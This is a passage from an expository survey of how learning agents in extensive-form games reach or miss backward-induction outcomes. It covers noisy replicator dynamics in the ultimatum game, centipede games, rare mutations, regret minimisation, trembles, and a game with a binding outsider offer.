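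If player 2 instead starts by yielding 20% of the time, the quantity is 0.32. Since $y(1-y)$ can't exceed 0.25, $x$ can't fall below about 0.22. When $x$ reaches that minimum, player 2 yields half the time. Continuing then starts to give the higher payoff, and play moves to the backward-induction outcome. This happens when player 2 starts by yielding more than about 15% of the time.

### Wrong beliefs that nothing contradicts

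Player 1 might also stop because of a mistaken belief. Suppose player 2 would always yield, but player 1 is convinced that player 2 would fight. Player 1 stops and never learns otherwise. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct at every node that play reaches but can be wrong elsewhere. This example is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would earn 2 by continuing.

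In a two-player game, someone watching only the moves couldn't tell whether player 1 stops because it wrongly believes player 2 would fight, or because play is at the Nash equilibrium where player 2 really would. With three or more players, two of them can hold conflicting beliefs about what a third would do, and play can then settle on an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. Enough experimentation corrects such mistakes, which is why Fudenberg and He's patient agents get as far as a Nash equilibrium.

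Learners can end up in the same position without having any beliefs. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, simulated an ultimatum game over 10 units in which the proposer demands between 1 and 9 and the responder has a largest acceptable demand. Their agents repeat actions that have earned high payoffs. In one run, the proposer settled on demanding 7 after about 27,000 rounds, although the responder would have accepted 8. In another, it settled on 6, although the responder would very probably have accepted 8.

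### A simulated ultimatum game

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) used the replicator dynamics to study a larger ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder 1 to 40 units of a 40-unit pie, and the responder's strategy is the smallest offer they would accept. Any of these offers can again be made in a Nash equilibrium, but in the only SPE the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts.

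Gale and colleagues started with each of the 40 strategies equally common in both populations. Almost all proposers ended up offering 9.

The starting payoffs suggest why. Only one responder in 40 accepts an offer of 1, so that offer earns the proposer about 1 on average, while an offer of 20 earns 10. Low offers therefore quickly become rare. A responder who refuses everything below 9 initially averages 19.6, compared with 20.5 for one who accepts everything, and this small disadvantage shrinks as low offers disappear.

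An obvious objection is that the replicator dynamics let low offers all but die out, when in reality somebody would occasionally make one and expose the cost of refusing it. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise. In each population, a fixed fraction of agents misread the game when they learn and adopt a strategy at random. For the share $x_i$ of proposers who offer $i$, the equation becomes

$$\dot{x}_i = (1-\delta_P)\,x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}) + \delta_P\left(\tfrac{1}{40} - x_i\right),$$

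where $\delta_P$ is the proposers' noise level, $\pi_i$ is the average payoff from offering $i$, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average over all proposers. Responders have a matching equation with their own noise level, $\delta_R$. The most common offer in the long run was:

| Responders' noise | Proposers' noise: 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
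| **0.01** | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **0.001** | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| **0.0001** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The long-run offer depends on how noisy responders are relative to proposers, and barely on the overall amount of noise. If both sides are equally noisy, the offer is 7, whether the noise level is 0.1 or 0.0001. If responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, it is 9. If they are a tenth as noisy, it is 2 or 3, and if they are a hundredth as noisy, it is 1. Responders hardly ever refuse an offer in any of these long-run states. When proposers offer 9, many responders would accept less, but enough would refuse to make a lower offer unprofitable.

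### Why the ratio of noise levels matters

Two forces affect how many responders would refuse a low offer. Proposers' noise keeps producing low offers, and refusing them costs money, so these responders become rarer. Responders' noise keeps producing new ones. This second effect is drift, meaning random or unselected change in behaviour at nodes where payoffs exert little or no pressure. Reducing both noise levels by the same factor weakens both forces equally, so the balance between them does not change.

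Gale and colleagues calculate this balance in a smaller game, where the proposer makes either a high or a low offer. The responder always accepts the high offer, which gives each player 2. The low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts it, and gives both nothing otherwise. If a share $y$ of responders would accept the low offer, it earns the proposer $3y$ on average, so the high offer is better for the proposer when $y$ is below 2/3.

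Random noise pulls $y$ towards 1/2. When nearly all proposers make the high offer and noise is small, $y$ stops changing where

$$\frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P} = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}.$$

For $y$ between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is at least $3+2\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, there is no such resting point, and play ends at the SPE. If responders are ten times as noisy, there is a stable state in which about 53% of them would accept a low offer. A low offer then earns about 1.6 on average, so proposers keep making high ones. The SPE is also stable in that case, so which of the two states is reached depends on where play starts.

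The same kind of noise would destroy the threat in the two-move tree, whatever the ratio. Player 1 stops only if player 2 would fight at least half the time. Noise pulls player 2 towards fighting half the time, but whenever player 1 continues by mistake, player 2 has a reason to yield, which pushes fighting below half. The threat could survive only if noise pulled player 2 towards fighting most of the time. So drift can protect an outcome that backward induction rules out, but only if it pushes behaviour at the unreached node far enough towards what supports that outcome.

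### Are responders really noisier?

Gale and colleagues argue that people are more careful when more is at stake. A proposer who misjudges an offer can lose most of the pie, whereas a responder who refuses a small offer loses little. To model this, they let each side's noise level depend on the gap $\lambda$ between the average payoffs of its best and worst strategies:

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\lambda}.$$

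Here $\beta$ is the noise level when nothing is at stake, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly noise falls as the stakes rise. The most common offer was 9 for each of the 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ tested. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the gap at the end is 31 for proposers and 9 for responders, which gives noise levels of about 0.003 and 0.01.

The argument needs more than the plausible assumption that people pay less attention to small stakes. In further runs with these values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Gale and colleagues started all responders with the same minimum acceptable offer. If that minimum was below 10, proposers who started with offers at least that high ended up offering exactly the minimum, even when it was 1. Noisier responders can therefore preserve a willingness to refuse low offers, but they did not create it in these runs. Gale and colleagues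 suggest that people bring this willingness from everyday bargaining, where power is more evenly divided and refusing can build a reputation for toughness.

The argument also depends on what confused responders do. In the model, they adopt a random minimum between 1 and 40, which averages about 20 and so is usually much higher than their current one. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that this upward bias is the main reason for the generous offers, and that the difference in stakes matters less. When they replaced the random jumps with small steps up or down, the model needed much more noise to produce similar offers (0.75 in their illustration, compared with 0.15 for random jumps). They also note that the model predicts fewer responders at each higher minimum, which doesn't match laboratory data.

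This criticism is serious for the model as an explanation of how people behave, but less so for the basic mechanism. Where payoffs have almost no effect on learning, even a slight bias in the noise can decide the outcome. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that different noise would produce different offers, and they ask readers not to remember their results for the 20% figure.

### Drift in larger trees

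In the two-move tree, SPE play reaches both nodes, so player 2 keeps getting evidence that yielding is better. In larger trees, the SPE itself often leaves some nodes unreached, and drift in the players' strategies at those nodes can undermine it.

The centipede game is a good example. Two players take turns to stop or continue, and in the version used by Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game*, continuing costs the mover 1 and gives the other player 3. With four moves, the payoffs are:

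| Where the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at node 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at node 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Player 1 stops at node 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 stops at node 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 4 |

At node 4, player 2 prefers 5 to 4 and stops. Player 1 should therefore stop at node 3, player 2 at node 2, and player 1 at node 1, which leaves both with nothing.

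Once player 1s always stop immediately, nothing player 2s would do later affects anyone's payoff. Suppose player 2s gradually drift towards continuing at node 2. When more than a third would continue, player 1s gain by continuing once and stopping at node 3, which pays them 2 if player 2 continues and −1 otherwise. Play then leaves the backward-induction outcome. Player 2s now have a reason to stop at node 2, and as they relearn this, player 1s go back to stopping immediately. Sandholm and colleagues cite simulations by Giovanni Ponti from 2000 in which play in a three-move centipede game cycled in this way under the replicator dynamics with small disturbances.

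Nöldeke and Samuelson (1993), in *An evolutionary analysis of backward and forward induction*, examined where play ends up when agents learn at random moments and occasionally mutate. They call an outcome locally stable if learning eventually leads back to it after a small disturbance to any set of strategies that produces it. This condition is demanding because strategies that produce the same outcome can differ in many ways at unreached nodes. They prove that every locally stable outcome is subgame perfect.

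However, some games have no locally stable outcome. For a class of games in which players see all earlier moves, Nöldeke and Samuelson show that the SPE outcome is always among those that remain in the long run as mutations become rare, though not necessarily the only one. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Backward and Forward Induction*, other outcomes also remain if the SPE outcome fails a strong test of local stability.

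The length of the game matters as well. Schlag and Cressman, in *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, analysed the replicator dynamics without mutations in games where players see all earlier moves and payoffs have no special coincidences. If every strategy is present at the start, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. At most one set of equilibria is stable, and play in that set follows the backward-induction path. Such a set is certain to exist if the game has no more than three decision nodes in a row. In a longer game that they constructed, play can start close to the backward-induction outcome, move away and never return. Cressman and Schlag, in a later version that adds rare mutations, conclude that this process fully justifies backward induction only in simple games, which among other things have two players and two actions at each node. (Hart's theorem gives conditions,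 including very large populations, under which mutation does single out the backward-induction outcome.)

### How long is the long run?

Even if learning eventually reaches the SPE, it may take so long that nobody sees it happen. Roth and Erev argue this using a simple learning rule. Each strategy has a score, and a player picks strategies with probability proportional to their scores. After each round, the player adds the payoff received to the score of the strategy they used. Players don't need to know what other strategies would have earned.

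In the ultimatum game over 10 units, proposers learn much faster than responders under this rule. Suppose each player starts with a total score of 10, spread evenly over nine strategies. If a proposer demands 5 and gets it, the probability of demanding 5 again rises from 11% to 41%. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1, so the probability of using that strategy again rises only from 11% to 19%. Proposers can therefore learn to make moderate demands before responders learn to accept extreme ones.

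Roth and Erev compared variants of this rule, running each 100 times from random starting scores. One variant permanently drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. Another keeps some experimentation going by crediting 5% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, and it reduces old scores by 0.1% per round.

After 100,000 rounds of the first variant, the SPE demand of 9 was the most common demand in 5 runs, while a demand of 6 was the most common in 23. In the second variant, which has experimentation and fading scores, 9 was the most common demand in 12 runs and 8 was the most common in 80 runs. Roth and Erev continued five runs of the second variant to a million rounds, and all five reached 9. But the two variants behaved much alike for roughly the first 10,000 rounds. A theorem about their limits would distinguish them clearly, but we could learn little from it about that early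 period, which is far longer than any laboratory experiment.

The same rule reached the SPE quickly in other games. In a market where ten buyers bid for one object, bids soon rose to the highest possible price. In a "best shot" game, two players contribute to a public good in turn, and only the larger contribution counts. Player 1 therefore does best by contributing nothing and leaving player 2 to contribute. By round 300, the median probability that player 1 contributed nothing was above 90%.

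A calculation by Gale and colleagues helps explain the difference. In their two-choice version of the best shot game, player 1 gets 0.4 from contributing. If player 1 doesn't contribute, the payoff is 3.7 when player 2 contributes and nothing otherwise. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for player 1 only if player 2 would respond to a refusal by contributing at most 11% of the time. If player 2's behaviour drifted towards an even split between contributing and not, player 1 would do better by not contributing.

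Gale and colleagues also found long delays in their simulations. With noise levels of 0.01 for proposers and 0.0001 for responders, the most common offer steadies at 9 after each agent has reconsidered its strategy about a dozen times, and eventually falls to 1. They expect random shocks to select the SPE over a still longer period, which they call the "ultralong run", but doubt that this is relevant to experiments.

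### Trying every strategy once

Learners can miss the backward-induction outcome even when play regularly reaches every node. In the model that Sandholm and colleagues study, an agent who reconsiders its strategy tries every strategy once, each time against a new opponent. It then adopts the one that earned the most, breaking ties in favor of the strategy that stops earliest.

In a centipede game with two moves, such agents always end up at the backward-induction outcome. With three or more moves, that outcome is unstable. If everyone stops at the first opportunity, nobody has a reason to change, but even a few new agents who continue for longer are enough to disrupt this outcome.

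Suppose that almost everyone in the four-move game stops at once, but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of each population stops only at their second opportunity and another $\varepsilon$ never stops. A player 2 who tries never stopping has about a $2\varepsilon$ chance of meeting a player 1 who continues. When the same player 2 tries the other strategies, they will almost certainly meet player 1s who stop immediately, and so earn nothing. Never stopping therefore earns the most in about $2\varepsilon$ of these comparisons, while only $\varepsilon$ of player 2s currently use it, so its share grows.

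For games with three to six moves, Sandholm and colleagues prove that there is exactly one other resting point and that it is stable. At this resting point in the four-move game, 11% of player 1s stop immediately, 50% stop at node 3 and 38% never stop. Among player 2s, 34% stop at node 2, 42% stop at node 4 and 24% never stop. The player 2s who never stop would always do at least as well, and sometimes better, by stopping at node 4. In longer games, almost all play continues until the last few nodes. Simulations of games with up to 20 moves showed the same pattern.

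The agents misjudge their strategies because they test each one against different opponents, so a worse strategy can look better by luck. Unreached nodes can't explain this, since play often reaches node 4. More trials reduce the effect of luck, but slowly. In the four-move game, player 2 earns an average of 2.2 by stopping at node 4 and 2.0 by never stopping. With 32 trials of each strategy, never stopping still scores higher in about 28% of comparisons.

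The backward-induction outcome becomes stable against small disturbances once the number of trials exceeds the number of moves. But in the four-move game, a change of strategy by 0.2% of player 1s is enough to move play away from it, at least for up to 100 trials. With 200 trials, play cycles, and between 16% and 45% of player 1s continue at the first node. Player 1s would be sure to end up stopping immediately only if they had exact information about their opponents.

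In *"Test two, choose the better" leads to high cooperation*, Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán (2022) found high levels of cooperation in the centipede game even when agents compare only two strategies at a time.

The same kind of learning has a different effect in the ultimatum game. In *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Lahkar and Mahanta 2025), proposers choose between offering half the pie, which responders always accept, and offering 1 unit, which they may refuse. If agents try each strategy once, play always reaches the SPE, where proposers offer 1 and responders accept. If they try each strategy twice and the pie is larger than 4, play from almost any starting point settles in a state where about 53% of proposers offer half. If they try each strategy three times and the pie is larger than 6, the SPE is stable, but so is a state where 21% of proposers offer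 half.

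## When does learning reach the backward-induction outcome?

Learners can reach the backward-induction outcome if they keep returning to nodes they would otherwise stop visiting, and if even rare visits are enough to correct bad choices there. Several theorems show this, but they differ in what causes the visits, how strongly learners respond to them and how long the correction takes.

### Rare mutations in large populations

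Hart places a separate population at every node of a game in which players see all earlier moves. Each individual has a single choice that it makes at its node. In every period, one random member of each population may change its choice. With probability $\sigma$, selection applies, and the individual switches to a choice that would earn strictly more against the current populations, if there is one. With a much smaller probability $\mu$, it mutates and adopts a random choice. Otherwise it keeps its choice.

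In the two-move tree, this process eliminates the threat to fight, much as noise did in the replicator dynamics. While every player 1 stops, mutations accumulate among player 2s until more than half would yield. Player 1s then gain by continuing, so play moves to the backward-induction outcome. Selection keeps it there because a mutant at either node now earns less than its peers.

Hart's second example has three players. Player 1 can stop, which gives everyone 0, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives everyone 1, or continue. If both continue, player 3 chooses between keeping 5, for payoffs of (−1, −1, 5), and giving it to player 2, for (−1, 5, −1). Player 3 would keep it, so player 2 should stop and player 1 should continue.

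Play then never reaches player 3, and that population drifts. If fewer than two-thirds of player 3s would keep the 5, player 2s gain by continuing. But this brings play to player 3's node, where selection quickly favours keeping the 5 again. Player 1s barely have time to react, so the backward-induction outcome survives. (In Nöldeke and Samuelson's model, where agents also hold conjectures about what happens at every node, the outcome where player 1 stops can survive in this game too.)

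The third example has two unreached nodes in a row:

| Where the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Player 3 shares | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Player 3 refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 3 would share, so player 2 would pass the move on to get 10, and player 1 should stop to get 4. If player 2s drift until fewer than a fifth of them would pass, player 1s gain by continuing. Player 3s have been drifting as well, and passing is worthwhile for player 2s only if more than 90% of player 3s would share. If fewer would, selection leads player 2s to stop. The last player 2 who would pass may disappear before enough player 3s have switched to sharing, and play can then stay for a long time at an outcome that is not subgame perfect. In small populations, play may spend a substantial share of its time there, however rare mutations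 are.

Large populations prevent this because mutants last longer in them. Suppose that everyone in the second example follows backward induction until one player 2 mutates and continues. The mutation lowers that individual's payoff, but it lasts until selection acts on that individual. With $\mu = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, such a mutation occurs about once in 2,000 periods. In a population of 10, the mutant lasts about 20 periods, so play reaches player 3 about 1% of the time. Selection therefore acts on player 3s in about 0.5% of periods, five times as often as mutation. In a population of 100, the mutant lasts about 200 periods, and selection acts fifty times as often as mutation.

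Reaching a node further from the usual path can require two mutations, but they don't have to happen at the same time, which they almost never would. A mutation at an unreached node doesn't lower the individual's payoff, so only another mutation of the same individual can undo it, and in a large population this takes very long. The mutant is usually still there when a mutation at an earlier node opens the path to that node. Selection therefore outweighs drift at the last node, then at the one before it, and so on back to the start.

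Hart proves that as mutations become rarer and populations grow, most individuals at every node, including unreached ones, make their backward-induction choice most of the time. The proof requires that the population size multiplied by the mutation rate stay above a fixed positive number. *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* (Gorodeisky, 2006) shows that this condition is unnecessary.

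The theorem seems to conflict with the simulations of Gale and colleagues, where noisy replicator dynamics preserved generous offers in the ultimatum game. The main difference is how selection responds to small losses. If one proposer in 10,000 offers 1 unit, a responder who would refuse it loses an average of 0.0001 units per round. Under the replicator dynamics, a loss this small creates almost no selection pressure, so noise can easily outweigh it. In Hart's model, the responder switches as readily as if the loss were large. Hart notes that if selection did depend on the size of the loss, it might be weaker in large populations, because a single mutant barely changes anyone's average payoff. The theorem still holds if individuals imitate each other and adopt a better choice more readily the more common it already is.

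Large populations and rare mutations are not enough by themselves to guarantee backward induction. The speed of adjustment also matters. In Hart's model, at most one individual per population can change in each period, and the proof relies on how long single mutants survive. Xu (2013), in *Evolutionary Stability in Finite Stopping Games Under a Fast Best-Reply Dynamics*, lets every individual change at every stage and gives examples where the backward-induction outcome is not stable in large populations. Xu (2013), in *The instability of backward induction in evolutionary dynamics*, also finds that a different equilibrium outcome can be stable at every population size.

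### Learning a value for each move

A single player can also learn to make good choices at each node by keeping a value for every move. The simplest such rule replaces a move's value with its latest payoff. Under this rule, one bad result can make a player permanently avoid a good move, and occasional exploration only partly solves the problem. In an example from Jehiel and Samet, a lone player chooses between a safe 2 and a second decision, which pays either 10 or −10. The player already knows which option pays 10 but sometimes picks the other while exploring. This lowers the value of moving to the second decision to −10, so the player takes the safe 2 until another exploratory move corrects the value. The player earns 10 only about half the time, no matter how rare exploration is.

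Jehiel and Samet therefore value each move by the average of all the payoffs that followed it. At each node, the player chooses the move with the highest average, but with a small probability $\delta$ picks a move at random. If the game has only one SPE, all players use this rule and $\delta$ is small enough, then with probability 1 there is a time after which every player makes the backward-induction choice at every node, except when picking at random.

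In the two-move tree, the values become correct at player 2's node first, because yielding always gives player 2 a payoff of 1 and fighting always gives 0. Once player 2 has tried both, it yields in 95% of visits if $\delta = 0.1$. Continuing then gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.9, compared with 1 for stopping.

Player 1 may learn this slowly. Suppose player 2 fought the first ten times that player 1 continued. Those ten payoffs of zero stay in player 1's average, so player 1 needs about 12 more tries before the value of continuing exceeds 1. Until then, player 1 continues only when exploring, in 5% of rounds, so the correction takes about 240 rounds. In a longer tree, this happens one node at a time, because each player's values settle only after the players who move later have settled on their choices.

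How much exploration is too much depends on the game. In Hart's third example, player 2 should pass only if player 3 shares more than 90% of the time, which requires $\delta$ to be below 0.2. If $\delta = 0.3$, player 3 shares 85% of the time, so player 2 would average 8.5 by passing and prefers to stop for 9. Player 1 then averages 4.25 by continuing and prefers that to stopping for 4. The players are responding correctly to each other's exploration, but they reach an outcome that backward induction rules out.

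The theorem also requires everyone to use the rule. A player who uses it against arbitrary opponents is assured of only about the payoff they could guarantee themselves whatever the others do. The rule is also less practical in large games, because a separate value for each move is useful only if play reaches the same node many times. Jehiel and Samet point out that almost every recorded chess position beyond the first few moves has occurred only once. They suggest grouping similar positions, but their theorem does not cover this.

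Laslier and Walliser (2005), in *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games*, prove a similar result without a separate exploration rule. They essentially apply Roth and Erev's basic rule to moves instead of strategies. A move's score is the total payoff the player has received after choosing it, and players pick each move with probability proportional to its score. When the SPE is unique, play converges to it with probability 1.

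When player 2 scores moves, a long run of stopping does not entrench its habit of fighting, because player 2 no longer credits "fight" with payoffs that the move did not affect.

The rule also keeps players experimenting. Scores never fall, and the total score at a node grows at most in proportion to the number of visits, so after $n$ visits the probability of trying any given move is at least some constant divided by $n$. These probabilities shrink, but their sum is infinite, so players never stop trying a move for good.

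They may try it extremely rarely, though. Suppose player 1 starts with a score of 1 for each move and player 2's initial scores strongly favour fighting. As long as player 2 keeps fighting, player 1's probability of continuing after $k$ stops is $1/(k+2)$. Player 1 would then continue about 13 times in the first million rounds, so player 2 would have very few chances to learn to yield.

### When is an experiment worth its cost?

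Players who follow these rules explore without considering what they might learn. A patient player can instead compare the cost of an experiment with the later benefit. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 2 always yields, and otherwise expects player 2 always to fight. Continuing once has an expected payoff of 0.2 instead of 1, so the experiment costs 0.8. If player 2 does yield, player 1 can earn an extra 1 in every later round. Let $\gamma$ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. The experiment is worthwhile if

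$$0.1\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.8,$$

which means that $\gamma$ must exceed 8/9. Player 2 needs no such experiment if it knows its own payoffs, because yielding is plainly better once player 1 has continued. A patient enough player 1 therefore discovers that continuing pays, and play reaches the backward-induction outcome.

In a longer tree, the incentive to experiment can disappear before play reaches the later moves. Suppose player 1 can stop for a payoff of 1 or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can end the game, which gives player 1 nothing and player 2 a payoff of 1, or pass to player 3. Player 3 can then give everyone 2 or nothing. Since player 3 also prefers 2, backward induction predicts that everyone gets 2. But suppose player 2 thinks there is only a 10% chance that player 3 would choose 2 for everyone.

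If player 2 moved in every round, the same calculation would apply, and player 2 would experiment whenever $\gamma$ exceeded 8/9. But player 1 learns that player 2 ends the game, so player 1 rarely continues. If player 2 moves only once in 100 rounds, any benefit from experimenting is far in the future, and player 2 would experiment only if $\gamma$ exceeded about 0.9988. At lower values, player 2 keeps ending the game because of a false belief, and player 1 keeps stopping because it correctly expects player 2 to end the game.

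Player 1's behaviour is then a best reply to what player 2 actually does, so this outcome is consistent with a Nash equilibrium. It illustrates why Fudenberg and He's result for patient learners does not establish subgame perfection. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine argued in 2006 that patient learners are more likely to keep false beliefs when those beliefs concern events two or more steps away from normal play.

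### What low regret leaves open

No-regret learning has guarantees that hold against any opponent, but it does not guarantee subgame perfection. If player 1 always stops and player 2 would always fight, both have zero regret, even though fighting would lower player 2's payoff if play reached its node.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for large game trees, instead runs a separate no-regret learner at each node. (If a player can't distinguish between several nodes, they share a learner.) *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) defines the value on which these learners rely. For player $i$ at a single node $h$, the value of action $a$ is

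$$v(h,a)=P_{-i}(h)\,u_i(h,a),$$

where $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff after taking $a$ at $h$. $P_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the other players and chance make the moves that lead to $h$, assuming that player $i$ does so too. The local regret for an action is its value minus the average value of the player's current choices at that node.

Suppose player 1 continues with probability $x$ and player 2 always fights. Player 2's local regret for not yielding is then $x(1-0)=x$. This regret is zero when player 1 always stops, so player 2 then has no reason to change, as in the replicator dynamics.

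CFR does help when a player's own earlier choice keeps a node from being reached. In the four-move centipede game, a player 1 who always stops at node 1 can still learn what to do at node 3, as long as player 2 would sometimes continue at node 2, because the factor $P_{-i}$ leaves out player 1's own decision to stop. Player 1 needs enough information to work out what would have happened after continuing, and seeing only the actual ending does not provide it.

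A learner is hindsight rational with respect to a set of alternative ways of playing if, looking back, none of them would have earned noticeably more per round. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) shows that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) achieves this for alternatives in which the player heads for a particular node, chooses differently there and then returns to its usual behaviour. This guarantee is at least as strong as having no regret about any fixed strategy. But it still measures alternatives against what the other players actually did, so a threat that nobody tests can survive.

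These guarantees are more useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games, CFR's average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, and regret per round shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. In general-sum games, which include most situations where an outside contract could be profitable, no-regret learning leads only to various kinds of correlated equilibrium.

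Trigger regret, a stronger measure, is how much a player would have gained by switching strategy whenever it was about to make a particular choice at a particular node. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, note that minimising it brings average play to an extensive-form correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator recommends moves as players reach their nodes and nobody gains by disobeying, but reaching it does not guarantee an SPE.

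According to Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, little is known about which correlated equilibrium no-regret learners reach. They add a mediator to the learning process to reach the equilibrium that is best for a chosen objective, such as the players' total payoff. The mediator learns what to recommend while an opponent searches for profitable ways to disobey, which turns the problem into a zero-sum game. This method is useful for computing good equilibria, but it doesn't show where players would end up without a mediator.

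### Forcing players to make mistakes

One way to make learners improve their choices at unreached nodes is to require every player to choose every action with at least a small probability $\epsilon$. Selten used such "trembles" in 1975 to define perfect equilibria, which are limits of equilibria in these modified games as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. If players see all earlier moves and trembles occur separately at each node, these limits are subgame perfect.

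Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, combine trembles with a modified version of CFR for two-player zero-sum games. Their method penalises strategies for moving too far from a reference strategy, which it updates periodically. They prove that, for a fixed $\epsilon$, the learners' current strategies converge to an equilibrium of the game with trembles. This last-iterate convergence is stronger than convergence of average strategies, because the average can converge while actual play keeps cycling.

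Small trembles make learning slow. The probability of reaching a node that requires $d$ trembles may be only $\epsilon^d$, which is one in a billion for three trembles with $\epsilon=0.001$. Large trembles speed up learning but distort the game. Ren and colleagues therefore start with large trembles and shrink them once regret is low at every node. They measure this regret as if play had certainly reached the node, which removes the factor $P_{-i}$. A player 2 who would fight therefore has a regret of 1 even if player 1 never continues.

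The method was tested on variants of poker and other small card and dice games. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1, regret at individual nodes fell quickly, but the strategies remained easy to exploit. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.001, regret fell more slowly, and in one version of the card game Goofspiel it did not improve at all. Shrinking the trembles gradually gave good results on both measures in all the games.

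*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) also achieves last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games, but without such penalties. It uses the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which strategies gain weight according to how far their payoffs exceed the average. The extension to game trees scales each node's update according to how likely play is to reach that node, so learning is again slow at rarely reached nodes.

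Outside zero-sum games, some of the clearest results concern potential games, such as those in which all players receive the same payoff. In these games, a single function tracks every player's incentive to change strategy. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a perfect equilibrium without randomisation is about as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, including in game trees. But in some potential games, players who keep switching to best replies reach a Nash equilibrium quickly and need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one. In others, the reverse is true, so trembles can also speed up learning.

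Players can satisfy the equilibrium conditions with extremely small trembles and still be far from any exact perfect equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues construct three-player games with identical payoffs for all players where this can happen.

Sahitaj and colleagues prove a last-iterate result for signalling games, which are generally not zero-sum. In these games, a sender with private information chooses a signal, and a receiver sees it and responds. The result covers equilibria in which each type of sender uses a different signal and every player has a uniquely best choice. If learning starts close enough to such an equilibrium, online mirror descent, a family of rules related to multiplicative weights, converges to it. But the games have as many signals as types, so these equilibria use every signal and reach every node where the receiver moves.

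The experiments also include equilibria where all types send the same signal, so the receiver's responses to other signals go untested. When an equilibrium of this kind was the game's only one, all four algorithms tested converged reliably. When a game had several equilibria, only PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, converged reliably, while the other three converged only partially or only from some starting points.

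## What do simple learning agents do when an outsider makes a binding offer?

In the Row and Column game, an outsider can demand a fee of 3 from Row and promise that, if Row refuses, the outsider will pay Row 2 whenever Row plays T. Backward induction predicts that Row pays the fee. Ramírez and colleagues had simulated agents learn this game through repeated play, but Row learned to refuse.

The agents learn the offer and the game that follows it as one combined game. Row has four plans because it can pay or refuse and then play T or B. Column also has four because it sees whether Row paid and can play L or R in each case. The table gives Row's payoffs, where "R, L" means that Column plays R if Row pays and L if Row refuses.

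| Row's plan | L, L | L, R | R, L | R, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay, then T** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Pay, then B** | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| **Refuse, then T** | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| **Refuse, then B** | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Both players use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.5, and all plans start with equal weight. Ramírez and colleagues also solve the replicator equations for the same game. The two methods agree in all four scenarios that they study:

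| Who makes the offer | Backward induction | What the agents learn |
|---|---|---|
| Column | Row pays: Row 7, Column 13 | Row refuses: Row 6, Column 12 |
| An outsider | Row pays: Row 7, Column 10, outsider 3 | Row refuses: Row 6, Column 14, outsider −2 |
| An outsider, and Row makes a counter-offer | Row refuses: Row 9, Column 15, outsider −2 | The same |
| An outsider who has defied a second outsider | Row refuses: Row 11, Column 15, each outsider −2 | The same |

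If Row refuses and Column plays R, Column gets an extra 2 from Row in the third scenario and from the second manipulator in the fourth. The prediction for the fourth scenario covers only what Row and Column do after the first manipulator has refused to pay the second.

### Who gains from the refusal

The outsider expected to earn 3 but loses 2, and would have earned 0 by making no offer. If Row pays with probability $\pi$, the offer earns $3\pi-2(1-\pi)$ on average, so it is worth making only if Row pays more than 40% of the time. Column doesn't face this risk in the first scenario, because it profits from the offer either way.

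Refusing hardly protects Row from manipulation. Row gets 6, which is less than the 7 from paying and much less than the 10 Row got before anyone made an offer. When an outsider makes the offer, only Column gains, getting 14 instead of 10.

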